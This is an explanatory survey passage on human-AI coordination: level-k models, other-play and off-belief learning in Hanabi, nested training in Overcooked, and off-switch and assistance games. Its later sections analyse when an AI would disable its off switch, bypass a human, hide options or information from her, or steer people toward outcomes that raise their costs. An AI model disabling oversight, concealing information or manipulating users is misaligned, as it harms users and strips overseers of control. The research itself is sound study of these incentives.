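Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models, nearly all of them much smaller, made the expected match only 20–30% of the time when one player knew more than the other. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. The usual error was to pick the word for the model's own profession, which the partner could not know. An AI that makes this error with a person will expect the person to act on information that only the AI has.

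The evidence from games with people is older. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 195 people played ten rounds with GPT-4 of a game where both players wanted to match but preferred different options. In earlier tests, GPT-4 had learned to predict a partner who alternated between the two options, yet kept choosing its own favourite. When the researchers made it predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate too, and this version also coordinated with people more often. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. It is still worth testing whether a model acts on its predictions of a partner, because tests made up only of questions would miss a failure to do so.

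### Keeping a belief over the human's level

Instead of assuming that everyone is solitary or everyone is pedagogic, an AI can treat the human's level k as a second unknown alongside her goal θ. After she takes action h, it updates both together:

b′(θ, k) ∝ P(h | θ, k) b(θ, k).

Suppose the AI in the garden thinks the person is equally likely to be solitary or pedagogic. When she keeps to the pavement, the chance that the grass is open falls from 50% to 20%. Asking is then worth 0.2 points on average (0.2 × 6 − 1), so the AI asks. If she replies that the grass is open, the AI also learns that she is solitary, because a pedagogic human would have walked on it. It can use this to interpret her route in the next garden.

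If half the people are solitary and half are pedagogic, an AI that always asked after seeing someone on the pavement would average 2.375 points, compared with 2.25 for the pragmatic AI. An AI that knew each person's level would average 2.625. The AI can approach that average only if it encounters situations where the two kinds of people behave differently. If the grass is off limits everywhere the person walks, she will always keep to the pavement, and the AI will never learn which kind she is.

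Inferring the human's level and β along with her goal also takes more computation. With 100 goals, three levels and five possible values of β, the AI has to track 1,500 combinations instead of 100, and to predict a pedagogic human it must first work out what a literal AI would do. There is also a conceptual difficulty, because the pedagogic human in these models is teaching a literal AI. An AI that is unsure of her level is no longer literal, so a careful teacher would have to consider how sure the AI is that she is teaching. The AI would then have to reason about her estimate, and so on.

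A more flexible model of the human may also fail to improve the AI's conclusions. When Milli and Dragan let each simulated person mix solitary and pedagogic choices, the model predicted the real teachers' moves far better, but a pragmatic AI that used it was no better at inferring the rules.

They use an example to show why a model that predicts people's actions better doesn't always help an AI infer their goals better. Three people have goal A and six have goal B. One person with goal A and two with goal B take the same ambiguous action, and everyone else takes an action that reveals their goal. The AI starts out treating the two goals as equally likely. If its model correctly gives each group a one-third chance of taking the ambiguous action, the AI remains undecided about the three people who take it. If its model wrongly gives people with goal B a two-thirds chance, its predictions are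 less accurate, but it favours B for all three, which is right for two of them.

The second model does better here only because its error compensates for the AI's prior, which should have favoured B from the start. With the correct prior, the first model would lead to the same conclusions as the second. But in general, a model can become more accurate about details unrelated to the goal and still be wrong about the few actions that distinguish one goal from another. Designers should therefore test a model of the human by how often the AI infers the right goal, as well as by how well the model predicts her next move.

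Milli and Dragan suggest making the AI easier to teach instead, possibly by keeping it simple enough for people to predict. A smaller penalty for asking questions would also help. If the penalty in the garden were 0.1 points instead of 1, the literal AI would average 2.95 out of a possible 3 with a pedagogic human and about 2.93 with a solitary one, so it would make little difference whether the AI could tell them apart.

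## Choosing a convention while both players adapt

Even an AI that knows how deeply a person reasons may not know what she means by pressing a blue button. In the two-button machine, a code that matches the colours and one that reverses them work equally well, so neither player can work out which one to follow just from knowing that a policy is optimal.

### Focal points

Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle such cases by converging on a focal point, a solution that stands out to everyone. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea famous in 1960 with the example of two people who lose each other in New York City and can't communicate. Any meeting place works if both go there, but many of the people he asked chose Grand Central Station. In the button example, matching colours stand out, although the payoffs don't favour them.

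Even a weak focal point can be enough to establish a convention. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that the person uses the matching code. Matching the colours then succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 40% for reversing them, so the AI should always match. A person who expects this should always press the matching button, which makes matching a firm convention.

The bias is hard to design for because it comes from shared experience and not from the rules of the game. An AI can't find it from the payoff table alone, and one that has learned what stands out to one group of people may misread another group.

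### Other-play

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) look for a convention that two players can find "zero-shot", meaning that they have never met and must coordinate at the first attempt. In their example, each player pulls one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers give 1 point and the tenth gives 0.9.

Researchers usually train AIs for common-payoff games by self-play, in which an AI practises with a copy of itself. Here it learns to pull one of the nine better levers and scores 1 every time. But another AI trained separately will probably have settled on a different lever. Two such AIs have about a one in nine chance of matching, for an average score of 0.11. They would do much better if both chose the 0.9 lever, which each could single out because it is the only one that differs from all the others.

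Other-play finds this lever by making one change to self-play. Before each practice game, the training program randomly relabels whatever could be swapped without changing the game, and it gives the two players different labels. "Lever 3" then usually refers to different levers for the two players, so there is no advantage in learning to pull it. Formally, the program looks for the pair of policies π₁ and π₂ that maximises

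E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where J is the expected shared payoff, φ(π₂) is the second player's policy after a relabelling φ, and the average is over all permitted relabellings. In the lever game, any policy that picks one of the better levers has a value of 1/9, while the policy of pulling the tenth has a value of 0.9.

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The players build five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. A player can give a hint that identifies every card of one colour or number in the partner's hand, but hints are limited. Three wrongly played cards end the game, and the maximum score is 25.

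A self-play AI averaged 24.0 points with itself but only 2.5 with AIs from other training runs. The AIs had developed private codes. One used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Relabelling the colours raised the score with AIs from other runs to 15.3. It also raised the score of a stronger self-play AI, which had learned to predict which cards were playable, from 17.7 to 22.1.

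Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an other-play AI and one with a self-play AI. They averaged 15.8 points with the other-play AI and 9.2 with the self-play AI. When different people played the same deck with the two AIs, the other-play AI won 15 of the 20 comparisons and lost three. This is encouraging for such a simple change, though pairs with the other-play AI still made three fatal mistakes in 45% of games.

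Other-play has two main weaknesses. Someone has to tell the program which things are interchangeable, and relabelling them doesn't block every private code. Swapping colours stops an AI from giving red a special meaning, but one of the AIs trained this way still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

Other-play can also have several best policies. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives an example with two levers and two rounds, in which players lose a point if they pull different levers. Players who matched in the first round can both pull the same lever again or both switch to the other. Each rule is optimal under other-play, but if one player repeats and the other switches, they lose a point in the second round.

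The two-button machine has the same problem. If the program may relabel the buttons without relabelling the objects, no code succeeds more than half the time. If it must swap red and blue on the buttons and objects together, both codes stay the same and still succeed every time. So other-play gives no basis for choosing between them, though most people would find the choice easy. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that focal points usually depend on meaningful labels, which their method deliberately ignores.

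### Off-belief learning and k-level training

Another way to prevent private codes is to stop the AI from reading more into an action than the rules of the game guarantee. In off-belief learning, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, the AI interprets its partner's past actions as if a fixed policy had chosen them, usually a random one at first. It plans its own moves assuming that both players will play well from then on. If a random partner hints that a card is red, the AI can conclude that the card is red, but not that it should play it. Since the AI learns nothing from the partner's choice of hint, a private code can't start. The training can be repeated in levels, with each level interpreting past actions as if the previous level's policy had chosen them, which brings back useful inferences in a controlled way.

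The k-level approach starts from a random player too, but trains each level as a best response to the one below. In an earlier attempt by Hu and colleagues, separately trained AIs at level 5 scored only about 2 points together in Hanabi. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) revived the idea in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, comparing training the levels one after another with training them all in parallel. They also tried adding a final AI that learns a best response to a mixture of all the levels.

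The table shows their average scores. The imitation program in the last column learned to predict human moves from about 209,000 online games.

| Training method | With itself | With AIs from other runs | With the imitation program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 16.0 |
| k-level, one level after another | 17.0 | 17.2 | 13.0 |
| k-level, in parallel | 22.3 | 22.1 | 15.9 |
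| k-level, in parallel, plus a final best response | 23.4 | 23.3 | 16.6 |

When the levels trained one after another, each could overfit to its partner from the level below. The level-5 AI scored 22.8 with the level-4 partner it had trained with, but 17.0 with level-4 AIs from other runs, and the share of games lost through three mistakes rose from 0.4% to about 20%. When the levels trained in parallel, the score fell only from 23.5 to 23.2, and the share of games lost this way stayed below 1%.

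Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of behaviour each AI encounters. In parallel training, the level below starts out almost random and keeps changing, so its actions are a less reliable source of hidden information. To check this, they trained a network to infer hidden information from the level-1 AI's actions. Its predictions were worse when the actions came from many stages of training instead of only the final one (a cross entropy of 1.70 against 1.58). An AI that trains with a changing partner therefore has to rely more on what the hints literally reveal.

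Off-belief learning did best between separately trained AIs, but it requires a simulator of the game during training. The k-level methods need neither a simulator nor a list of symmetries, but they depend on the choice of level 0 and fail in the lever game. With a random partner, each better lever has an expected score of 0.1, and the 0.9 lever has an expected score of 0.09. A level-1 AI therefore picks one of the better levers arbitrarily, and every higher level copies that choice.

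All the scores with the imitation program are well below those between AIs. No people took part in this comparison, so it is only indirect evidence about which method would work best with them. An AI with no private codes may still fail to understand the conventions that experienced human players use.

### Why adapting can make coordination harder

Players who meet repeatedly can try a convention and adjust, so they don't have to choose the right one the first time. But when both adjust at once, they may keep failing to coordinate.

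Suppose that in the bridge example, the person starts an arch and the AI starts a beam. Each then makes the best response to the other's last choice, so she switches to a beam and the AI switches to an arch. They keep switching every round and earn nothing, although both are responding sensibly to what they have just seen.

They can break the cycle if one of them is slower to switch. If the AI copies her last choice only half the time, they match after two rounds on average and then stay matched. But two-thirds of the time they settle on two beams, the worse convention, because it is the only choice they can match on in the first round after the mismatch.

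Such cycles also occur in trained systems. In *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) paired several AIs with adaptive partners in a cooking game. The AIs trained by standard methods kept alternating between recipes without settling on one.

No learning algorithm for the AI can guarantee cooperation with every adaptive partner, even if, for each partner, some simple fixed policy would work well. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove this in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*.

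In this model, two players repeat the same game forever. Each has a finite set of actions, and the AI knows the payoffs but not its partner's policy. The measure of success is regret, which here is the average payoff the AI would have earned by playing the best fixed action from the start, minus the average it actually earns.

Some partners make low regret impossible in an uninteresting way, because they never forgive a mistake. One partner might cooperate as long as the AI pulls the left lever and stop forever after a single pull of the right lever. Another might do the reverse. The AI has to pull a lever in the first round, and either choice would permanently end cooperation with one of these partners.

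Loftin and Oliehoek therefore require the partner to be open-ended. If the AI commits permanently to an action, its long-run average must not depend on anything that happened before. Every early mistake is then forgivable. Their theorem says that for any learning algorithm and any N of at least 3, there is a game with N actions per player and an open-ended partner for which the regret is at least

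½[(N − 2)/N − δ]²,

where payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ can be as small as one likes. With ten actions, this is about 0.32.

Suppose there are ten equally good levers, and a match pays 1. If the AI's algorithm eventually settles on one lever, the partner can pull levers at random until the AI has almost certainly settled. The AI must have had at most a 10% chance of settling on at least one particular lever. From then on, the partner pulls that lever whenever the AI pulled it in the previous round, and otherwise continues at random. An AI that had always pulled that lever would average 1, but the learning AI will probably be stuck on another lever, averaging 0.1.

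If the algorithm never stops exploring, the partner can estimate how long the AI will stay with its current lever, act at random for slightly longer than that, and then match the AI. Any lever would yield a reward of 1 if the AI stuck with it, but the AI almost always leaves too early to find out. An algorithm that chooses at random between settling and exploring can reduce the loss from each kind of partner, but it can't avoid both losses, which is why the general bound is lower.

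These partners know the AI's algorithm in advance and exploit it, which no ordinary user would do. The proof may also depend on a partner whose policy no computer could run. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable algorithm could cooperate with every computable open-ended partner. The result is therefore not evidence that an AI will usually fail with people.

Ordinary learners can also cause milder versions of the problem. In fictitious play, a standard model of learning, a player makes the best response to the other's average behaviour so far. If the AI has pulled the left lever 1,000 times, a partner who learns this way won't switch to the right lever until the AI has pulled that one more than 1,000 times. An AI that gives up after 500 attempts will wrongly conclude that the partner never switches.

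A guarantee therefore needs some assumption about how the partner adapts. The regret bounds of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, for example, hold only if the human follows a particular learning algorithm. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that the partner adapts rationally, given some belief about the AI. One version of this assumption limits how many levels deep the partner reasons, as in a cognitive hierarchy.

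### Training an AI with partners that adapt

In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) turn this suggestion into a training method. They use a version of the video game Overcooked in which two players can make any of three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each player's side of the kitchen, so the players must choose the same recipe without discussing it. Each pair plays several times in a row.

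The training has three levels:

- Level 0 consists of fixed, hand-designed policies, each of which pursues a recipe without modelling its partner.
- Level-1 partners train with several of these fixed policies and learn to work out which recipe the other player is making.
- The level-2 AI trains with a set of level-1 partners, whose policies no longer change between games but still tell them how to respond to what the AI does.

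The method approximates a level-2 I-POMDP by using a neural network to summarise the play so far. The AI chooses its next action from this summary, without calculating nested beliefs explicitly.

The players learned complementary roles. Level-1 players usually waited, committing to a recipe after their level-0 partner in 85.5% of games. The level-2 AI learned to break the deadlock by leading. It committed first in 79.6% of games with new level-1 partners, and when it did, the partner adopted its recipe 84% of the time.

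The AI succeeded in 82% of games with adaptive partners it had not met in training. Biswas and colleagues also trained five other architectures the same way. In the table, "standard training" means training only with fixed level-0 partners.

| Architecture | Standard training | Nested training |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL's own | 63% | 82% |
| LiAMx | 35% | 92% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
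| LiAM | 50% | 70% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |

Every architecture did better after nested training, and three scored higher than NestRL's own. The training method therefore seems to matter more than the architecture. The ranking of the architectures is less certain, because Biswas and colleagues tested each with partners built on that same architecture. The unfamiliar partners were also trained the same way as the familiar ones, with different random seeds, so they may have been much easier to understand than a person would be.

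The results also vary with the setup. In the test reported in the group's shorter paper, nested training had a 90% success rate and LIAM never succeeded.

In a harder version of the game, each partner could make only some of the recipes. The AI learned to pick up an ingredient and watch how the partner reacted. Partners who could make the corresponding salad fetched the other ingredient after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for those who couldn't. NestRL succeeded in 77% of games and the others in 28% to 41%, but only NestRL had nested training in this comparison. It still recovered poorly from wrong guesses. When the first ingredient didn't suit the partner, the AI switched in 61% of games and succeeded in only 21% of those.

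### Does nested training prevent private codes?

Biswas and colleagues compared nested training with co-training, in which two AIs adjust to each other at the same time. The co-trained AIs succeeded in 100% of games with their training partners but 18.75% with partners from other training runs. With the same change of partners, the success rate of AIs with nested training fell by 4.9 to 27.7 percentage points. Some co-trained AIs failed together even when they had learned to make the same salad, so the choice of recipe wasn't the only obstacle.

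The paper also includes a proof that nested training can't produce signalling conventions. It defines these as joint solutions that rely on arbitrary behaviour irrelevant to the task and are incompatible with every other joint solution. The proof assumes that the hand-designed level-0 policies contain no such signals and that the policies at each level stay fixed while the next level trains. It also assumes that the AI learns a policy that fully succeeds with each of at least two training partners.

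Given these assumptions, the conclusion follows almost directly from the definition. If an AI works perfectly with partners who don't use a signalling convention, it can't be following a convention that works only with partners who do. The theorem doesn't show that a real training run will find such a policy, and it doesn't rule out arbitrary habits that are compatible with some other solutions.

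In Hanabi, training the levels one after another still produced arbitrary codes, even though it also started from a signal-free policy and kept each lower level fixed. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because each AI had only one partner to learn from and its best response was approximate. Variety among the training partners probably explains much of the success of the other two methods. Parallel k-level training uses partners that keep changing, and NestRL uses a set of different partners.

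The most useful evidence comes from a study in which 25 people played with NestRL and with PACE, for two rounds of five games each. The pairs delivered the salad in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. NestRL's success rate tended to rise within a round, while PACE's stayed flat. The participants also felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it as more adaptive. These results support the claim that practice with simulated adaptive partners can help an AI work with people. But the study didn't include the other architectures after nested training, so we can't tell from it whether people would have done even better with one of those.

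An AI that leads also decides which convention the pair follows. This is harmless in a game where all three salads earn the same reward, but if the person preferred one, an AI that always committed first might lead her to another.

### When the AI and the person have different costs

The players' interests can differ more sharply than this, and the way the AI adapts can then determine who benefits. Suppose a person sets the speed h of a machine tool, and an AI sets the speed m of its cooling fan. She wants to run the tool at speed 4 and dislikes the fan's noise. The AI wants the fan to match the tool, and it also wants the tool to run slowly to reduce wear. Their costs, which each tries to minimise, are

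her cost = ½(h − 4)² + ½m²

AI's cost = ½(m − h)² + ½h².

If she takes the fan's speed as given, she chooses 4, and the AI matches it. This is the Nash equilibrium. But if the fan responds immediately, she can learn that running the tool faster also makes the fan louder, and her best choice is to slow down to 2. That outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player leads by choosing an action with the other's best response in mind. The table also includes the case where the AI commits to running the fan at three times the tool's speed.

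| | Tool speed | Fan speed | Her cost | AI's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| She leads and the fan matches the tool | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| The AI commits to three times the tool speed | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 0.4 |

In the last case, she slows the tool almost to a stop to avoid the noise. This is her best response to the AI's policy, but it leaves her much worse off than when she leads.

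Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) tested this kind of interaction in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*. In each of three experiments, 20 people moved a cursor or touched a screen to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height showed their cost, which depended on their own action and that of an AI they couldn't see. The AI's cost function was the same as in the fan example, but the people's was different.

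In one experiment, the AI used gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting its action in the direction that reduced its own cost. When it adapted slowly, people ended up near the Nash equilibrium, but when it adapted quickly, they ended up near the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the human leads, which lowered people's costs. If people had used simple gradient descent too, the AI's speed would not have changed where the pair settled. They must have been accounting for its reactions in some way, although they didn't need to understand the game to do so.

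Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, with 30 people in each condition. They also tested a display that showed what the person's cost would be at nearby positions if the AI's action stayed the same. With this display, the outcome moved towards the Nash equilibrium.

The fan example suggests why. Information that is accurate for a fixed AI can mislead someone who works with an adaptive one. With the tool and fan both at 2, such a display would show her cost falling from 4 to 2 if she raised the tool's speed to 4. But the fan would then speed up too, and her cost would rise to 8.

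In another experiment, Chasnov and colleagues had the AI estimate how people responded to its actions. It tried pairs of slightly different policies, measured how the person's behaviour changed, and chose the best policy given that response. After people adapted to the new policy, the AI repeated the process. Its policies moved towards an equilibrium in which each player correctly predicts how the other responds. The change was better for the people and worse for the AI, although the shift in the players' actions was not statistically significant.

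Who got that benefit depended on the costs in the experiment. If the same procedure starts with the fan matching the tool's speed, it ends with the fan running at about 1.6 times that speed. The person's cost rises from 4 to about 5.8, while the AI's falls from 2 to about 0.8. An accurate model of how people respond can therefore help either the person or the AI.

The last experiment clearly favoured the AI. It tried slightly different rules for responding to the person, compared its own costs under each, and moved towards the rule that gave it the lower cost. Over repeated trials, it steered people close to the outcome it would have chosen if it had controlled both players' actions, without estimating what they wanted. People's costs rose even though they still chose good responses to each rule, because the AI chose which rule they had to respond to.

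The tasks were brief and abstract, and the participants couldn't see the AI's actions or negotiate with it. People with more time and information might resist being steered, for example by refusing to respond to a rule that harms them. But the experiment suggests that whether people adapt successfully to an AI is a poor measure of its helpfulness.

The same kind of search could help the person if she and the AI had the same cost. In the fan example, the AI would learn to leave the fan off, and she would run the tool at 4 for a cost of zero. But the AI would need to measure her cost to run this search, and in an assistance game only she knows it.

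## When the AI knows things the human does not

In the assistance game, only the human has private information, but in practice the AI often has some too. A coding assistant may have found a bug that the user hasn't seen, while only the user knows how much a crash would matter to her. Each then has to infer what the other knows from the other's choices. For example, if the assistant usually works alone but stops to ask for permission, the user can take the question as a sign that it has found a problem.

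Most research on this situation concerns a single decision: whether the AI should act on its own or leave the choice to the human.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts with an AI that has no private information. The AI is considering an action worth U to the human, and only she knows U. It can act immediately, disabling its off switch if necessary, or switch itself off. It can also tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Both players receive U if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't.

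Suppose U is equally likely to be 4 or −2. Acting immediately yields 1 on average, and stopping yields 0. Waiting for a human who never makes mistakes yields 2 on average, because she allows the action when U is 4 and blocks it when U is −2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad.

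The AI therefore doesn't need a separate rule that makes it accept being switched off. It benefits from the switch because the human presses it only when the action is bad. If the switch instead stopped the action at random half the time, waiting would yield only 0.5, and the AI would do better to disable the switch.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability q. Waiting then yields

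½ × 4(1 − q) − ½ × 2q = 2 − 3q,

which is better than acting only if q is below 1/3. A more confident AI tolerates fewer mistakes. If it is 90% sure that the action is worth 4, acting yields 3.4 and waiting yields 3.6 − 3.8q, so q must be below about 5%. An AI that is certain gains nothing by waiting. Sometimes this is reasonable: Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

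Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the softmax formula models this. With β = 1, the human in the example blocks the good action 2% of the time and allows the bad one 12% of the time, so waiting yields 1.84 on average.

A designer could get the AI to always wait by making it very uncertain about what the human wants, but an AI that knows too little can't choose a useful action to propose. In the paper's calculations, the AI was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and excess uncertainty did more harm when there were more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the AI can learn about U only from the human's decision. If the AI had another source, it might disable the switch, learn U, and then decide for itself.

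In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add a stage in which the human first tells the AI some of her preferences. In their example, she compares risottos with different amounts of butter, and the AI uses a statistical model to estimate how much she would like a new recipe. It then makes the new recipe, does nothing or leaves the choice to her. They find that she has no reason to lie, and that the AI has a reason to keep its off switch only if it is still uncertain about her preferences. They also consider people who can't rank some of the options, perhaps because they judge food by several standards at once. Such a person might stop the AI even if the new recipe isn't worse.

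Benavoli and colleagues also criticise an earlier version of the game for assuming that an irrational human tries to make the result as bad as possible. Under that assumption, q would be 1 in the example above and waiting would yield −1. It is more plausible to assume that an irrational human makes ordinary mistakes.

### When both players have private information

In a footnote, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an off switch would be useful even if the AI knew exactly what the human wanted, because she might know a fact that the AI didn't. The AI might also have information that she lacks, so *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player a private observation before the AI chooses whether to act, stop or wait.

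In the paper's main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code for the job, either legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff from running the code. Not running it yields 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
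|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human learns nothing about the code from its request. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code would yield an average of −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where the average would be 2. The pair earns 1 on average.

The optimal joint policy averages 1.75. The AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person follows the same rule as before, refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0. This rule is right for modern code, but she would block legacy code on version 1.0, where it works, and allow it on version 2.0, where it fails. With legacy code, waiting would yield −0.5 on average, while acting yields 1.

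So an AI can do better by bypassing a perfectly rational person, even though both receive the same payoff, because she lacks a fact that the AI can convey only by choosing whether to ask her. This holds even if she infers nothing from being asked. Garber and colleagues also study a human who decides from her own observation alone, and in this example she would follow the same rule.

The AI can always wait if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, as in the original off-switch game. If the AI knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never has to wait. Both results are proven, and they hold even if neither player can see the whole situation.

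Garber and colleagues argue that an AI that bypasses the human is a concern even if it does so only when this raises the payoff for both. The payoff function may leave out some of what the human cares about, so an AI that maximises it may still do something she would have wanted to stop.

The AI also has to know how reliable its own information is. Suppose it sometimes mistakes one type of code for the other. Running apparent legacy code without asking is still better as long as the error rate is below 37.5%. But if the AI were wrong half the time and believed it was always right, it would run the code anyway, and the person would have no chance to stop it. It would average 0.5 in these cases, when waiting would have yielded 1.

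### How more information can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues show that the AI can defer less as the human learns more, and defer more as the AI itself learns more, contrary to what one might expect.

In a variant of the file example, the computer may run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code may be type A or type B. Again, all combinations are equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
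| **Version 1.0** | 1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | 3 |
| **Version 2.0** | 3 | 3 |

At first, the person sees only the first digit of the version number. She agrees to run the code on version 2.0 and refuses on the other two, where running it loses points on average. The AI's best policy is to wait with both types, and the pair averages 1 point.

Now suppose the human can see the full version number. She can benefit from type B code on version 1.1 by approving code there too. But this rule would be wrong for type A code on both 1.0 and 1.1, so the AI runs type A code without asking and defers to her only on type B. The average payoff rises to 1.33, but the AI now defers half as often.

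An AI can also defer less when it knows less. In another of their examples, an AI can try to fix all the bugs in a person's code but may introduce new ones. Only the person knows whether she is a novice or an expert.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Expert** | −4 | −1 | 2 |

If the AI can distinguish all three cases, it acts alone when there are many bugs, because this helps both kinds of programmer. Otherwise it waits, and only novices agree. The average is 1.83. If the AI can't distinguish "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases, because the benefit to experts when there are many bugs outweighs the harm to them when there are some. It then waits only when there are few bugs, and the average falls to 1.67.

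Unlimited communication can remove the problem. If the AI can send the human everything it has observed, it can always let her decide, and if she can send it everything she has observed, it never has to wait for her decision. Allowing more messages never lowers the best payoff the pair can reach, but it can make the AI defer less if the AI can still send only a few. Garber and colleagues prove that a single additional message can change the best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

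For example, suppose the AI could make any of three observations but has only two messages. If it acts alone after one of the observations, it can use a separate message for each of the other two, so the human knows exactly what the AI has seen whenever it asks. If the observation without a message is by far the most common, the AI will rarely ask. Taking messages away from the human can also make the AI wait less, even though the AI then knows less about what she has seen.

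Garber and colleagues built these examples to prove that such effects are possible, and they leave open how often the effects occur in practice. Even so, the examples show that a designer can't assume a better-informed user will have more control over the AI.

### Why an AI might limit what the human sees

In these games, the AI can't change what the human observes. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) asks whether an AI that shares the human's payoff would ever have a reason to interfere with what she observes. The paper calls an action observation-interfering if another action would have had the same effects and earned the same immediate reward, but given the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than a second if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second.

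Often the AI has no reason to interfere with what the person observes. Suppose the AI tries to install a program on a remote computer, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which yields 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a report, she should not run it, so the pair gets 0. If the AI turns on error messages, she can run it only when the installation has worked, and the pair averages 0.5. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which RLHF gave an AI a reason to hide errors. They prove that if the AI has no private information, there is at least one optimal joint policy in which it never interferes with the person's observations.

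An AI that has private information may interfere with what a human sees in order to pass that information on. In one example, a person wants to install one of ten versions of a program. She can see which versions are available, but only the AI knows which ones will work with her other software. If it can't send her a message, its best policy is to hide the versions that won't work. She can then pick any version left on the list.

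Hiding an item removes information if the human doesn't know why the AI hid it. But if the human knows the AI's policy, she can also infer from the shorter list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish between interference by single actions and interference by a whole policy. They prove that there is always an optimal joint policy in which the AI's policy as a whole doesn't interfere.

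If the AI can send unlimited free messages, it doesn't need to hide anything for this purpose. In practice, messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the incentive to hide things to still matter even for an AI that can write to its users.

Hiding options can also waste what the human knows. In the paper's model game, each of five products is worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees one of these numbers, and the AI may see the other. The AI can hide some products before she chooses. Suppose the AI sees its number for all five products, and she always picks the available product with her highest number. If the AI hides nothing, the average payoff is 1.33. If it hides everything except the product with its highest number, the average is also 1.33, because she can't use her information. Hiding the two or three products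 with the AI's lowest numbers raises the average to 1.42.

In simulations, Emmons and colleagues found that an AI with more private information had a stronger incentive to hide products. When the simulated person chose almost at random, the AI did best by leaving only one product visible, even if it knew less about the products than she did.

An AI may also interfere to find out what the human wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer specialises in graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about who made the processor. Both computers specialise in ordinary processors, so her choice will reveal only which manufacturer she prefers. If the AI makes one look like a graphics machine, her choice will reveal which type of processor she prefers, and the AI can use that when it schedules her later jobs.

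This incentive disappears if she uses her choice as a code, for example by picking the first computer to mean that she prefers graphics machines. But this would be unnatural, especially if she prefers the other computer. A more practical solution is to let her tell the AI what she wants. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both players can send unlimited messages, the AI does not need to interfere, either to learn what the human wants or to pass on private information.

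The behavior is called "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the AI's policy can still form accurate beliefs about how likely each possibility is. But a user who doesn't know the policy would wrongly believe she had been offered a graphics machine, and most people would call that deception.

Human error can create an incentive to interfere even if neither player has private information. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The AI can show her a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which only identifies the right setting. With the summary, she expects the right setting to be worth 4.

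If she chooses by the softmax formula with β = 1, she averages 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The manual does worse because she chooses the wrong setting 27% of the time when she learns that only 1 point is at stake. A perfectly rational person would average 4 with either, so the incentive would disappear.

The result depends on how noisy her choices are. At β = 0.1, she averages 2.60 with the manual and 2.39 with the summary, because she chooses more carefully when she knows that 7 points are at stake. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every positive β there is some game in which the AI should interfere, but the AI would need an accurate model of her mistakes to recognise such a game. The formula also leaves out the effort of reading a long manual, which is probably the more common reason to prefer a summary.

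### When the human ignores what a question reveals

*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The AI has reason to accept oversight because of the rewards it has learned, rather than because it is uncertain about the human's goal. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) uses the same choices but gives both players private information.

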